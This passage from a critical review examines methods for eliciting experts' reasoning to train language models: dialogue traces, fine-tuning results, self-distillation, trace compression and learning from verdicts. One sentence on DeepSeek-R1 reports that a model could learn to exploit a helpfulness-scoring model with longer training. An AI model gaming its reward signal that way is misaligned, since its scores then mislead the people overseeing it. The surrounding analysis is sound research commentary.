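Zou decides when to stop questioning Xu about a judgment. If Xu decided, he would stop soonest on the judgments that seemed most obvious to him, which are probably the ones where he leaves out the most because of the expert blind spot. Zou stops when he can find no more gaps and thinks another question would produce only rationalisation. Both acknowledge that this makes the whole method depend on Zou's timing, since stopping too early leaves a step hidden and going on too long adds false reasoning to the trace. They also accept that nobody can tell from a trace's length which has happened.

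The rule seems to depend on people giving their real reasons first and inventing others only when those run out. This may sometimes be true, as with the boy at the wheel of fortune, who began with an honest "I don't know" and invented an explanation only under pressure. But Nisbett and Wilson's participants often gave false explanations in answer to the first question, seconds after making the judgment, so stopping sooner would not have helped.

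It is also unclear how Zou could recognise a rationalisation. He and Xu write that such reasoning may be "highly self-consistent on the surface", so looking for gaps in it may not expose it. His questions may even help Xu construct a rationalisation, because when Xu fills a gap that Zou points out, the trace becomes more complete whether Xu remembered the missing step or made it up.

They guard against rationalisation mainly by choosing participants who care more about the truth than about their reputation, because they attribute it largely to experts defending their authority or showing off. An expert who does either would certainly produce bad traces. But Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which people had little pride at stake. The students who misjudged the effect of the crib had no authority to defend and were presumably sincere. Choosing honest experts should reduce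 self-serving reasons, but it will do much less about reasons that honest people invent without realising.

A plain "I don't know" from the expert may be a better signal than Zou's sense of timing. Her later answers may still be true, since a good question can jog her memory. The laboratory could mark every reason she gives after saying it, then check those reasons separately, or train one model with them and another without them.

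### Twenty dialogues and twenty written traces

Zou and Xu tested their method by comparing 20 traces from their dialogues with 20 that Xu wrote alone on the same topics, mostly decisions in detective and mystery fiction. The dialogues took about three hours. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every trace from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without being told how it was made. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equivalent.

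| Quality | Dialogue | Written alone | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 | 0.00000002 |
| Completeness of the steps | 2.91 | 2.63 | 0.26 |
| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.86 |
| Claims tested by counterfactuals | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 | 0.0001 |

The dialogues scored far higher on naturalness than the written traces, and every dialogue outscored every trace. But the scoring instructions defined naturalness as the presence of trial and error, hesitation and self-correction. Speech usually contains these, and Zou and Xu deliberately kept them in the transcripts, so the result confirms only that the transcripts read like speech.

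It also doesn't show that the questioning made any difference, because the dialogues differed from the written traces in two ways. Xu was speaking instead of writing, and he had Zou with him. Zou and Xu believe that an expert talking alone into a recorder preserves many more false starts than one who writes. A third set of traces, with Xu talking alone, would have separated the two effects and taken perhaps another hour or two of his time. Some independent evidence also favors speech. Ericsson and Simon cite a study by Jeanne Silveira in which written answers to a creativity test differed markedly from spoken ones, apparently because writing made people evaluate and censor their ideas. If most of the benefit comes from speaking, a laboratory could get it without finding a questioner with Zou's unusual qualities.

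Hesitation isn't evidence of honesty either. An expert who is inventing a reason may pause, start again and correct himself just as much as one who is remembering.

The quality most relevant to tacit knowledge is whether a trace states the premises an expert would normally take for granted. Questioning is meant to draw these out, but it made no difference. Zou and Xu suggest several explanations. The models may have given credit for jargon, counting a phrase like "narrative load-bearing wall" as an explicit premise when it concealed several. Xu may be unusually explicit even when he writes alone. And neither he nor Zou had trained in asking about hidden assumptions. If Xu has become more explicit through long practice with Zou, experts might need a questioner only for a while before they could write good traces alone, but nobody has tested this.

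The scoring method may also have been unsuited to the task. A model can identify the premises a trace mentions, but any it lists as missing are guesses. Zou and Xu could instead use a checklist, as in the colonoscopy study. They would list every consideration that came up in either version of a judgment or in a later interview, then count how many each version contained.

Completeness was slightly higher for the dialogues, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Zou and Xu estimate that about 50 samples would make it statistically significant. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that about 60 traces of each kind would give only a 50 per cent probability of a significant result, and about 120 would give 80 per cent. The models' ratings of which traces were complete also agreed no more than expected by chance, so more reliable scoring may matter as much as more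 traces.

The low score for counterfactuals is more surprising because Zou and Xu consider them so important. A score of 1 meant that a trace had no counterfactual branches, and the dialogues averaged only 1.5. Zou and Xu attribute this partly to strict scoring and partly to their own lack of training. The dialogues seem to have contained so few counterfactual questions that the experiment provides very little evidence about what such questions can achieve.

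Xu's written traces had clearly higher information density. Zou and Xu had predicted this, and they dismiss the extra density as conclusions packed into technical terms afterwards. This may be partly true, but they offer no evidence that the written reasons were less faithful to Xu's thinking than the spoken ones. Density is also measured per unit of length, so a long dialogue could contain more information in total than a short written trace.

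Their measure of agreement between the models is also puzzling. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Zou and Xu report −0.06 for naturalness and attribute it to the lack of variation within each group. But all three models gave the dialogues averages of at least 4.7 and the written traces averages of 1.4 or less, so alpha calculated over all 40 traces should be close to 1. The reported figure may come from treating the two groups separately, or it may be an error. The difference in naturalness is still clear from the averages, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the other agreement figures.

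Zou and Xu were also the only pair tested, and they had devised the method and scoring themselves. They acknowledge that one successful pair is not strong evidence that the method would work for others. More importantly, none of the five scores measures whether Xu's stated reasons were the ones behind his judgments, or whether they would help anyone predict his next verdict. A fluent and sincere rationalisation could get full marks on all five. Zou and Xu examined the effect on a model's judgment in a separate experiment, where they used their dialogues for fine-tuning.

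## What a model learns from experts' written reasoning

### A hundred traces about fiction

Zou and Xu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 100 traces from their dialogues and tested it on 20 pairs of options from their own benchmark. Each pair contains a better and a worse way to handle the same decision in a story. They scored each option by how much the context raised the probability the model gave it, presumably measured in bits. They then subtracted the worse option's score from the better one's, and took a larger difference as a sign that the model responds more strongly to what the story requires.

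Fine-tuning raised the average difference on the literary pairs by 9.58, from about 14 to about 24. If training had no effect, a gain at least this large would occur about 4 per cent of the time (p = 0.041). The effect size (Cohen's d), which is the average gain divided by how much the gains vary between pairs, is 0.50, usually considered medium. On 20 pairs of factual options, the average difference fell by 3.04, which could easily be chance.

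Zou and Xu saved a copy of the model after each of 12 passes through the traces and tested seven of the copies. The figures above are for the copy from the fifth pass, which they chose based on its p-value and effect size.

| Passes through the traces | Literary change | p-value | Factual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.54 | 0.273 | −1.37 |
| 3 | +4.12 | 0.226 | −2.34 |
| 4 | +7.87 | 0.049 | −1.64 |
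| 5 | +9.58 | 0.041 | −3.04 |
| 6 | +8.41 | 0.095 | −0.97 |
| 8 | +9.57 | 0.077 | −3.04 |
| 12 | +11.71 | 0.062 | −1.15 |

Choosing the best of seven copies on the same 20 pairs makes the result look stronger than it is. The p-values also come from a one-sided test, which counts only improvements. A two-sided test would roughly double them and put all seven above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. It is somewhat reassuring that the literary change is positive in all seven copies and the factual change in none, although the copies are stages of a single training run, not separate experiments.

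Zou and Xu's main claim is that training improved literary judgment selectively. They tested each group of pairs against zero but not against the other group. A rough calculation from their figures gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between the groups, so the evidence for a selective effect is suggestive at best.

The measure can also rise when the model's preference between the two options hasn't changed at all. Suppose the model gives them these log-probabilities, in bits:

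| | Better option, no context | Better option, with context | Worse option, no context | Worse option, with context | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −40 | −60 | −46 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| After training | −72 | −46 | −66 | −52 | 26 − 14 = 12 |

With the context, the better option is 6 bits more probable than the worse one both before and after training. The score doubles only because training made the better option less probable than the worse one when the context is missing. Zou and Xu say that the model's uncertainty without the context stayed about the same, but they give no figures. They also don't report how many of the 20 pairs the model got right, which would show more directly whether its verdicts changed.

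They had planned a second test that did not depend on their own benchmark. They took passages from stories published after the model's original training data ended, and compared the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models gave to the author's words. The log-probability was 0.813 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) lower under the fine-tuned model, which means it gave each token, on average, about 57 per cent of the probability the original model gave it. The log-probability also fell for news, by 0.609 bits per token, and for popular science, by 0.732.

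Zou and Xu explain that training concentrated the model's probabilities on the style of the traces, lowering the probability of all other text. This is plausible because the fall was so general. But it fits badly with their argument that judging and writing are the same ability in a language model. If they are, training that lowers the probability a model gives to good published fiction also makes the model less likely to write it. Zou and Xu had said beforehand that a rise on this test would be evidence of better writing.

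The model also got worse at predicting what Xu would write. Its error on 11 traces that Zou and Xu had kept out of training rose with every pass, from 2.73 to 4.62. In the usual units, this means the typical probability it gave to the next token of an unseen trace fell from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 100. Zou and Xu reply that this measures how well the model reproduces Xu's wording, not his judgment. This is fair, since a model could predict his verdict without predicting his sentences, but they did not test whether it agreed with his verdicts on new stories.

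The experiment does not test their claim about chosen loss, because they never compared training with and without the kinds of knowledge they exclude. Their benchmark covers large decisions, such as plot turns and how characters respond, so it could not have detected what a model loses when it isn't taught judgments such as "this sentence doesn't read right". They also did not train a model on a similar amount of ordinary writing about fiction, such as reviews, so the gain may not have required an expert's reasoning.

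They also did not test their belief that models learn especially well from changes of mind. They think a sentence such as "first I judged X, but given Y, I chose Z" helps because it shows which consideration changed the verdict. To test this, they could rewrite each trace as a plain statement, "choose Z because of Y", and train one model on the original traces and another on the rewritten ones.

### Why more information need not help

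The theorem behind Zou and Xu's "mathematical guarantee" for informative traces is that

H(X|Y,Z) ≤ H(X|Y),

where X is a creative choice, Y is everything that constrains it, and Z is the information in a new trace. Besides assuming correct probabilities, it describes someone who consults Z while predicting X. In fine-tuning, nobody shows the model the trace when it judges a new story. The training program has already used the trace to change the model's probabilities, and the theorem does not imply that they change for the better.

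If the true probabilities are P and the model's are Q, the model's average surprise at what actually happens is

−Σ P log₂ Q = H(P) + D_KL(P ‖ Q).

The first term is the uncertainty in the choice, which training cannot affect. The second is the model's error, which training can increase or reduce. Suppose an editor prefers the first of two continuations 90 per cent of the time, and the model gives it a probability of 0.7. The entropy of the model's prediction is 0.88 bits, and its average surprise is 0.64 bits. If training raises the probability to 0.99, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits, but the average surprise rises to 0.68 bits. The model has become much more certain but slightly less accurate. A model that was completely certain of the wrong continuation would have zero entropy.

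Zou and Xu's paired test partly guards against this, because a model scores well only if the context favours the better option. Their theoretical argument has no such safeguard. It would be closer to right for an ideal learner that started with sound assumptions and updated them exactly as probability theory requires. Such a learner could expect to improve, on average, with each trace. Fine-tuning doesn't update a model this way, since 12 passes through the same 100 traces in effect count the same evidence 12 times.

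Giving a model more relevant information can lead it astray. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model longer and longer portions of another model's reasoning about competition mathematics problems. On 68 to 75 per cent of the problems, the model reached the right answer with one portion but failed with a longer one that contained it. Some of this may be luck, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but Fan and colleagues also suggest that the extra reasoning can distract the model.

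### Steps left out for human readers

Mathematics provides much better evidence about whether models learn from experts' reasoning, because researchers can check the answers. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, studied problems too hard for a model to solve by itself. Training with rewards for correct answers does little on such problems, because the model never gets a reward. Experts can write solutions, though a single one may cost over $1,000. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model on human solutions as written, it became worse at mathematics.

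They attribute this to what they call didactic shortcuts, steps that experts leave out because human readers can fill them in. In a geometry solution, an expert may rely on an angle being acute without proving it, or write "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and give only the result. A student can stop and do the algebra, but a model trained on the solution learns to write the result straight after the equation, and so to skip work it needs to do. Human solutions also rarely show the false starts and corrections that help a reasoning model reach an answer.

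Their remedy is to have the model rewrite each solution before training on it. In the simplest version, the researchers give a frozen copy of the model the problem and the human solution, and tell it to work through the problem as if for the first time, without skipping steps or mentioning the solution. The rewritten solutions were about four times as long as the originals.

Models that already reason at length kept referring to the solution despite these instructions, so the researchers had two copies of each such model write the traces together. The copy that was not given the solution proposes each token. If the copy that was given the solution assigns that token a probability of at least 0.8, the token stays. Otherwise, the second copy chooses the token. Most of the trace therefore follows the model's normal way of reasoning, while the expert's solution guides it.

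Rewriting creates a new problem, which Mendes and colleagues call rationalisation shortcuts. A copy that is given the next result may force its derivation to reach that result, for instance by ignoring a part of an expression that doesn't fit, much as an honest expert may invent a reason for a verdict she has already reached. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate these false steps along with the sound ones.

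To discourage this, they use a third copy of the model that sees only a list of the numbers and expressions in the solution, usually with the final answer. With no argument to follow, it tends to jump from one result to the next. For each token, training then minimises

D_KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ D_KL(student ‖ shortcut copy),

where the student is the model in training, the teacher is the copy with the full solution, and γ is 0.1. The first term pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the second pushes them away from those of the copy that takes shortcuts.

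Suppose there are two possible next steps, checking a sign or stating the result. The teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, while the shortcut copy gives 0.1 to checking and 0.9 to stating the result. The student's best probability for a step is then proportional to

(teacher's probability ÷ shortcut copy's probability^γ)^(1/(1−γ)),

which works out at 0.56 for checking the sign and 0.44 for stating the result. The adjustment is small, but the training program makes it at every token.

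Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is Alibaba's instruction-following version of the model Zou and Xu used. The researchers trained it further on 417 problems from an American mathematics competition, after it had failed all 32 attempts at each one. The table gives the percentage of new problems it solved on a single attempt and, after the slash, in at least one of 128 attempts.

| Test | Before training | Rewards for correct answers | Rewritten solutions with the contrast |
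|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8 / 51.7 | 9.0 / 53.3 | 8.8 / 63.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1 / 41.0 | 4.2 / 40.0 | 4.3 / 46.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8 / 33.5 | 7.7 / 32.8 | 6.4 / 37.8 |

The method made the model much more likely to find a solution somewhere among many attempts, but hardly changed its first answer. This is useful when a program can pick out the right answer from 128, but would be less useful to an editor, who would have to read them all.

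Both parts of the method seem to matter. On BeyondAIME, imitating the teacher without the contrast raised the 128-attempt score from 41 to 44, and adding the contrast raised it to 46. Imitating the shortcut copy lowered it to 38.1. The researchers also gave the model only the final answer and trained it on whatever solution it made up to fit. This left the model worse than it was before training, as had imitating the human solutions directly. The model needed something in the human solutions beyond the final answer, but it could use them only after rewriting them.

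Models also differed in how much of a written solution they could use. The same rewriting method gave Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, no benefit on BeyondAIME. Its 128-attempt score stayed at 24 per cent, and its single-attempt score fell from 0.64 to 0.47 per cent. One model may be able to fill in a step that another cannot, so what a written solution is missing depends on which model will learn from it.

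### Familiar wording and correct reasoning

Missing steps are only part of the difficulty. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Shape of Thought* that models can learn more from another model's mistaken solutions than from correct human ones. They had a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, attempt problems from standard training sets many times, and sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on human solutions, the larger model's correct solutions, or its incorrect ones. The smallest Gemma model, with two billion parameters, solved the following percentages of new problems.

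| Test | Human solutions | Human solutions, paraphrased | Model's solutions, wrong answers | Model's solutions, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 29 | – | 40 | 38 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 22 | 28 | 26 | 29 |

This model learned little about competition mathematics from the human solutions. It had already scored 17 per cent before any fine-tuning, when the researchers gave it four worked examples.

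One of the two explanations Chandra and colleagues give is that a solution with the wrong final answer may still contain mostly sound reasoning. They found only minor errors in six of ten failed solutions by Gemma, and fundamental flaws in four of ten that reached the right answer. One of these four, for a problem about the number of ways to choose a course of study, counted some ways twice but still reached the correct total of nine.

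Their other explanation is that models learn more easily from text resembling what they would write themselves. To test this, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding any detail. As the table shows, training on the paraphrases improved results in both mathematics and programming. The paraphrases helped a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model even more. It scored 30 per cent after training on the human solutions and 37 per cent after training on the paraphrases, higher than with either set of model-written solutions.

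The paraphrasing result suggests that an expert's reasons can be complete and correct but worded in a way that doesn't suit the learner. Questioning the expert further would not fix this. But wording may not be the full explanation. Paraphrasing reduced perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for the model to predict, by only about 3 per cent, which seems unlikely to account for a gain of seven points. The paraphrasing model may also have made some steps clearer despite its instructions. The researchers also report the best score each model reached at any point in training, as Zou and Xu nearly did, although they treated every set of solutions the same way.

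Familiar wording alone is not enough. When Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, the small model predicted them much better at the start of training than it predicted the human ones. But training on them reduced its score on competition mathematics to 8 per cent. Correct answers also mattered in Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The small model scored 36 per cent after training on correct solutions and 16 per cent after training on incorrect ones.

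Other researchers have found the same mismatch. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026), a model fine-tuned on raw human solutions did substantially worse than one fine-tuned on reasoning it had written itself, with part of the human solution as a guide. The first model still did worse after both had further training with reinforcement learning.

The problem also occurs with reasoning that people did not write. In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks on websites, using recorded actions with reasoning from a different source. When they kept the actions but had the model write its own reason for each one, its success rate on unfamiliar websites rose from 17.0 to 21.2 per cent with their best selection of training examples, and from 16.5 to 18.2 per cent with randomly chosen examples.

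The model in that experiment wrote its reasons after the researchers had told it which action to take, so the reasons were rationalisations by design, but they still helped. A laboratory that only wants better performance may therefore not need to know how the expert reached her decision. But if it wants the written reasons to show how she judges, it cannot treat a higher success rate as evidence that they are accurate.

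A model can also pick up the form of its training examples without learning to reason better. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a model whose average reasoning length grew from 7,148 to 8,361 tokens after fine-tuning on worked examples. Most of the increase came in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. The researchers think the model was copying the examples' long-windedness. Zou and Xu deliberately keep an expert's hesitations and changes of mind in their traces, which could have a similar effect. A model might learn to write "but then I thought again" without learning when an editor would reconsider.

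### How much of a trace is redundant

Human solutions seem to be too short for models, but the reasoning that models write is often longer than another model needs. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed the middle of model-written traces, about 20 per cent of the tokens, and fine-tuned models on the beginnings and ends. The average score on three mathematics and science tests rose from 73.5 to 75.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 65.8 to 67.5 for an eight-billion-parameter one. One of the tests has only 30 problems, so the improvements may be partly chance, but removing the middles clearly did little harm.

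Keeping only the beginning or only the end of a trace usually gave worse results than keeping both and cutting the middle. Hwang and colleagues found that the beginning sets up the problem and the end settles the answer, while the middle tends to contain repeated checks, unnecessary elaboration and backtracking. This is some evidence against Zou and Xu's belief that changes of mind are the most useful part of a trace, although an expert's change of mind may contain more information than a model's repeated check of the same sum.

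When Hwang and colleagues had another model shorten the traces by rewriting them, the average score fell to 60.1. This was far worse than the result of crudely cutting the traces, perhaps because the summarising model changed the wording and disturbed the structure of the reasoning.

Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, had more success with rewriting, but it still reduced accuracy. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large models and had other models compress them to between 8.6 and 21 per cent of their original length. In all 14 comparisons, a model trained on the full traces was more accurate than the same model trained on compressed ones, though the difference was often small. With one set of traces, a nine-billion-parameter model scored 86.6 per cent when trained on the full versions, 83.4 per cent when they were cut to about a seventh of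 their length, and 81.7 per cent when they were cut to about a twelfth. Training it on answers alone gave at most 78.1 per cent, and some of the models trained that way broke down completely.

The two experiments are compatible if perhaps a fifth of a typical model-written trace is unnecessary and most of the rest helps a little. Griot and colleagues also compared their compressed traces with the openings of full traces, cut to the same length. The models predicted the openings more easily but usually learned less from them. The choice of which parts to keep therefore matters as well as the length, and how easily a model predicts a trace is a poor guide to how much it will learn from it.

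In Fan and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary model given part of a reasoning model's trace as a hint could solve problems with, on average, only 11.9 per cent of the trace's tokens. It needed no hint for between 36 and 50 per cent of the problems. Even a good trace adds little for those problems, and for the others a few sentences may be enough to lead the model to the right approach.

The traces in these experiments came from models that check and repeat themselves at great length, whereas experts tend to leave things out, so the results don't show that four-fifths of an editor's trace could be cut. Expanding human solutions fourfold helped, while compressing model-written ones to a seventh of their length lowered scores by about three points. Both results depended on what the model being trained could fill in for itself.

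### DeepSeek's case against human reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek largely avoided using human-written reasoning to train its R1 model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers explained that such reasoning is hard to collect in large amounts and carries human biases. They added that a model that imitates it may never do better than the people who wrote it, or discover methods that people don't use.

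The researchers therefore began with a model called R1-Zero, which they trained only on whether its final answers were right and in the required format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. During training it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well in mathematics without imitating human traces. The researchers also hypothesised that human traces would have held the model back, but they did not test this by training a matching model on human traces first.

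R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers started with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning in a more human style, and later added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly reduced the model's performance.

For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer, the researchers used a second model to score helpfulness. They used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because the model could learn to exploit them with longer training. DeepSeek's success therefore provides the least evidence about the kind of judgment a laboratory would hire an editor for.

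Since then, researchers have found uses for human reasoning even in mathematics. Mendes and colleagues chose competition problems so hard for their model that training it with rewards for correct answers helped little, while rewritten human solutions helped it find answers it would otherwise have missed. Their approach avoids part of DeepSeek's objection, because the model takes the method from the expert but works out the steps in its own way. Finding experts to write the solutions is still expensive.

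### Beyond mathematics and code

Most of these experiments used problems with a definite answer. For such problems, it is fairly safe to let a model rewrite an expert's reasoning, because researchers can test whether training on the rewrites produces more correct answers. A model could just as easily expand an editor's comment that "this sentence doesn't read right" into a sensible paragraph about rhythm and emphasis, but neither the laboratory nor the editor could check whether the paragraph gave the reason for her judgment. The record would then contain an invented explanation where the editor had given none.

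Rewriting may also remove what the editor has to teach. A mathematical argument can be paraphrased safely because its validity doesn't depend on the choice of words. But if the editor rejects a phrase because it is the first one anybody would think of, rewriting her comments in words to which the model assigns higher probability may blur the distinction she is drawing.

The few results from other fields are mixed. Mendes and colleagues also tried their method on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, training on 1,529 examples with experts' answers and the scoring criteria. The overall score stayed at 0.16. The score for taking the patient's context into account rose from 0.00 to 0.09, while the score for following instructions fell from 0.63 to 0.57. More than half of the questions in Griot and colleagues' training data were medical, and training on full traces still gave the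 highest overall accuracy there, but these were exam questions with one correct option. They test whether a model can reach an agreed answer, which is different from testing whether it shares an expert's taste.

Contrasting two copies of a model might still be useful for fiction. A laboratory could give one copy the editor's verdict and her reason, and the other only her verdict. Training the model towards the first copy and away from the second would emphasise what her reason adds and give less weight to explanations that any reader could have made up from the verdict.

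## Learning judgment from decisions instead of reasons

The laboratory could also have the editor accept or reject passages without giving reasons, and the model would have to learn the pattern in her decisions. As with preference rankings, her tacit knowledge can enter the training data even if she can't describe it, and she isn't pushed to invent an explanation. Psychologists tried this on human judges decades before language models existed, using only weighted sums.

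### Formulas that outdo the judges they copy

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg analyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, some still in training, who had each used 861 psychiatric patients' scores on a personality questionnaire to judge whether the patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg worked out the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that person's judgments. He chose the weights without using the patients' actual diagnoses, yet on average the sums predicted those diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did.

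This technique is called judgmental bootstrapping. Robyn Dawes found the same effect in a university committee's ratings of graduate applicants. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), he compared Goldberg's result with those of some cruder formulas.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The psychologists, on average | 0.28 |
| Weights fitted to each psychologist's judgments | 0.31 |
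| Random weights, each in a sensible direction | 0.30 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 |
| Weights fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The fitted formula beats the psychologist because it is consistent. A tired psychologist may judge the same scores differently in the afternoon, but the formula never does. It also drops anything the psychologist saw in the scores that a weighted sum can't express, and the lens model equation, which psychologists use to analyse such judgments, shows when that matters:

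r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Here r is the judge's correlation with the truth. Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the truth, Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge, and G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between the two sums' errors. The formula fitted to the judge has a correlation of G·Rₑ with the truth.

Suppose G is 0.8, Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.8. The formula scores 0.48 and the judge scores 0.384 + 0.48C. If the judge departs from the formula only through random slips, C is zero and the judge does worse, at 0.384. If C is above 0.2, the judge does better, because enough of the departures reflect real skill. Bootstrapping removes both the slips and the tacit skill, so it helps only when the slips do more harm than the skill does good. This seems to have been true of most of Goldberg's psychologists.

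The formula also seems to have gained little from how heavily each psychologist weighted each score, since random weights did almost as well and equal weights did better. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining the information. This counts against Zou and Xu's view that an expert's judgment lies in the combining. But the questionnaire had already turned each patient into a few numbers, whereas much of an editor's skill may lie in noticing what there is to score.

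Goldberg could also check the formulas against diagnoses. There is no similar check for the editor's verdicts, so a model that was more consistent than she is would appear to disagree with her. Here too, showing her the disputed passages again after a few weeks would help identify which disagreements came from her own slips.

### Investors' labels

Language models can learn from verdicts on ordinary documents, without anyone first turning the documents into numbers. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026), by Sarah Su and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes six routine tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor or where the boilerplate in an email begins. Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. For example, an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland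 and one about his threat of new tariffs on China both concerned geopolitics and finance, but only the second was relevant.

| Model | Average agreement with the investors' labels |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, told only what the task was | about 50% |
| Frontier models, with instructions written by experts | mid-70s |
| Best frontier model | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, basic training on labels | 73.5% |
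| Qwen3-235B, full training method | 84.7% |

Su and colleagues argue that instructions convey only what an expert can put into words, while training lets a model develop its own judgment. The best trained model did make 30 per cent fewer mistakes than the best frontier model. But the experts' instructions had already added about 25 points, so the experts could evidently put much of their judgment into words. They suggested, for example, adding a label for news that is relevant but uninteresting, such as a small company's share offering, which is financial news but of little use to someone who invests on broad economic trends.

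The comparison also changes several things at once. The instructions were tested on one group of models and the training on another. Basic training, which rewarded Qwen for matching the labels, brought it only to about the level that the frontier models had reached with instructions. The last 11 points came from improvements to the training method, such as rotating between the six tasks. A fairer test would give the same model the instructions, the labels or both. Stronger frontier models have since come out and might narrow the gap.

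The labels had to come from people with the right judgment. The Bridgewater team first bought labels from vendors that used non-expert annotators, and models trained on them performed poorly because many of the labels were wrong. Expert time was expensive, so the team trained a model on the vendors' labels, ran it on the same documents, and had experts recheck only the cases where its output differed from the label. This method finds isolated mistakes without much expert time, but it can miss consistent ones. If the annotators had marked every small share offering as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and no expert would have seen those labels.

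The post appeared on the website of Thinking Machines, which sells the tool Bridgewater used for the training, so both companies had an interest in a good result. Bridgewater says it found the same pattern on many other internal tasks but gives no figures for them.

### Inferring the tutors' advice

Experts' decisions can also be used to put their judgment into words. Biederman and Shiffrar found the cue for sexing chicks by comparing the areas that an expert had circled, although he had never described it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used a language model for a similar task with mathematics tutors.

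The researchers used online tutoring conversations that ended with a young pupil's mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. They gave GPT-4o 320 of these examples and had it write out how the experts decide what to say. The resulting list had eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking a probing question and encouraging another attempt. The researchers compared it with a three-step framework that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

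In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote replies to 122 new mistakes using either the experts' framework or the inferred guidance. Replies written with the inferred guidance scored 0.246 points higher on a ten-point scale that averaged usefulness, caring and how human the reply sounded. In the second, people who had never tutored mathematics wrote the replies themselves, with about 90 people in each group. Those without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts on usefulness and caring combined. Those who read the experts' framework scored 0.43 points below the experts, and those who read the inferred guidance scored 0.09 points above them, which was 0.517 points higher than the framework group.

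Most of the advantage was in tone. The novices who read the inferred guidance wrote more caring replies than those who read the framework, but not clearly more useful ones. The inferred guidance included an instruction to start by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies from novices who read it began with something like "Good try". In the experts' framework, encouragement was only one of many strategies.

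The framework therefore seems a poor record of what the tutors could have said. The reader has to classify the error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it, which helps with analysing a tutor's decisions but is not much help to a beginner writing a reply. When Cho and colleagues made GPT-4o fit its own guidance into three steps, that guidance no longer clearly beat the framework in either experiment.

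They also tried two sheets of general teaching tips from university websites. GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with these tips as with the inferred guidance. They scored at least as well on caring, but lower on usefulness, by 0.4 points with one sheet and 0.6 with the other. So people had already put the advice about tone into words, and the inferred guidance did not clearly beat the experts' framework on usefulness. The experiments show that a model can quickly extract good advice from decisions, but they are weak evidence that it found anything the experts couldn't have told a better interviewer.

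The scores came from language models, mainly GPT-4o itself. Eight student tutors rated some of the replies, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more. The graders scored GPT-4o's replies 0.675 points higher than the experts' own, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a reply agrees with the experts.

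The method also needs a capable model and enough examples. Guidance inferred from only one to three conversations gave unstable results. When the researchers used Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from 2024, the guidance it inferred worked no better than no guidance and worse than the experts' framework.

### Explaining a silent solver's moves

An expert that can't give reasons makes a cleaner test. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used poker solvers, which are programs that calculate near-perfect strategies. In a given situation, a solver might fold 75 per cent of the time and call the other 25 per cent, so that opponents can't predict it. It produces these probabilities without any explanation.

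The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, each situation with a rough summary of the solver's choice, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and had it write eight possible explanations. All of these were rationalisations, since the model already knew the choice. The researchers then hid the summary and measured how much each explanation helped the model recover the solver's probabilities. In bits, the score is

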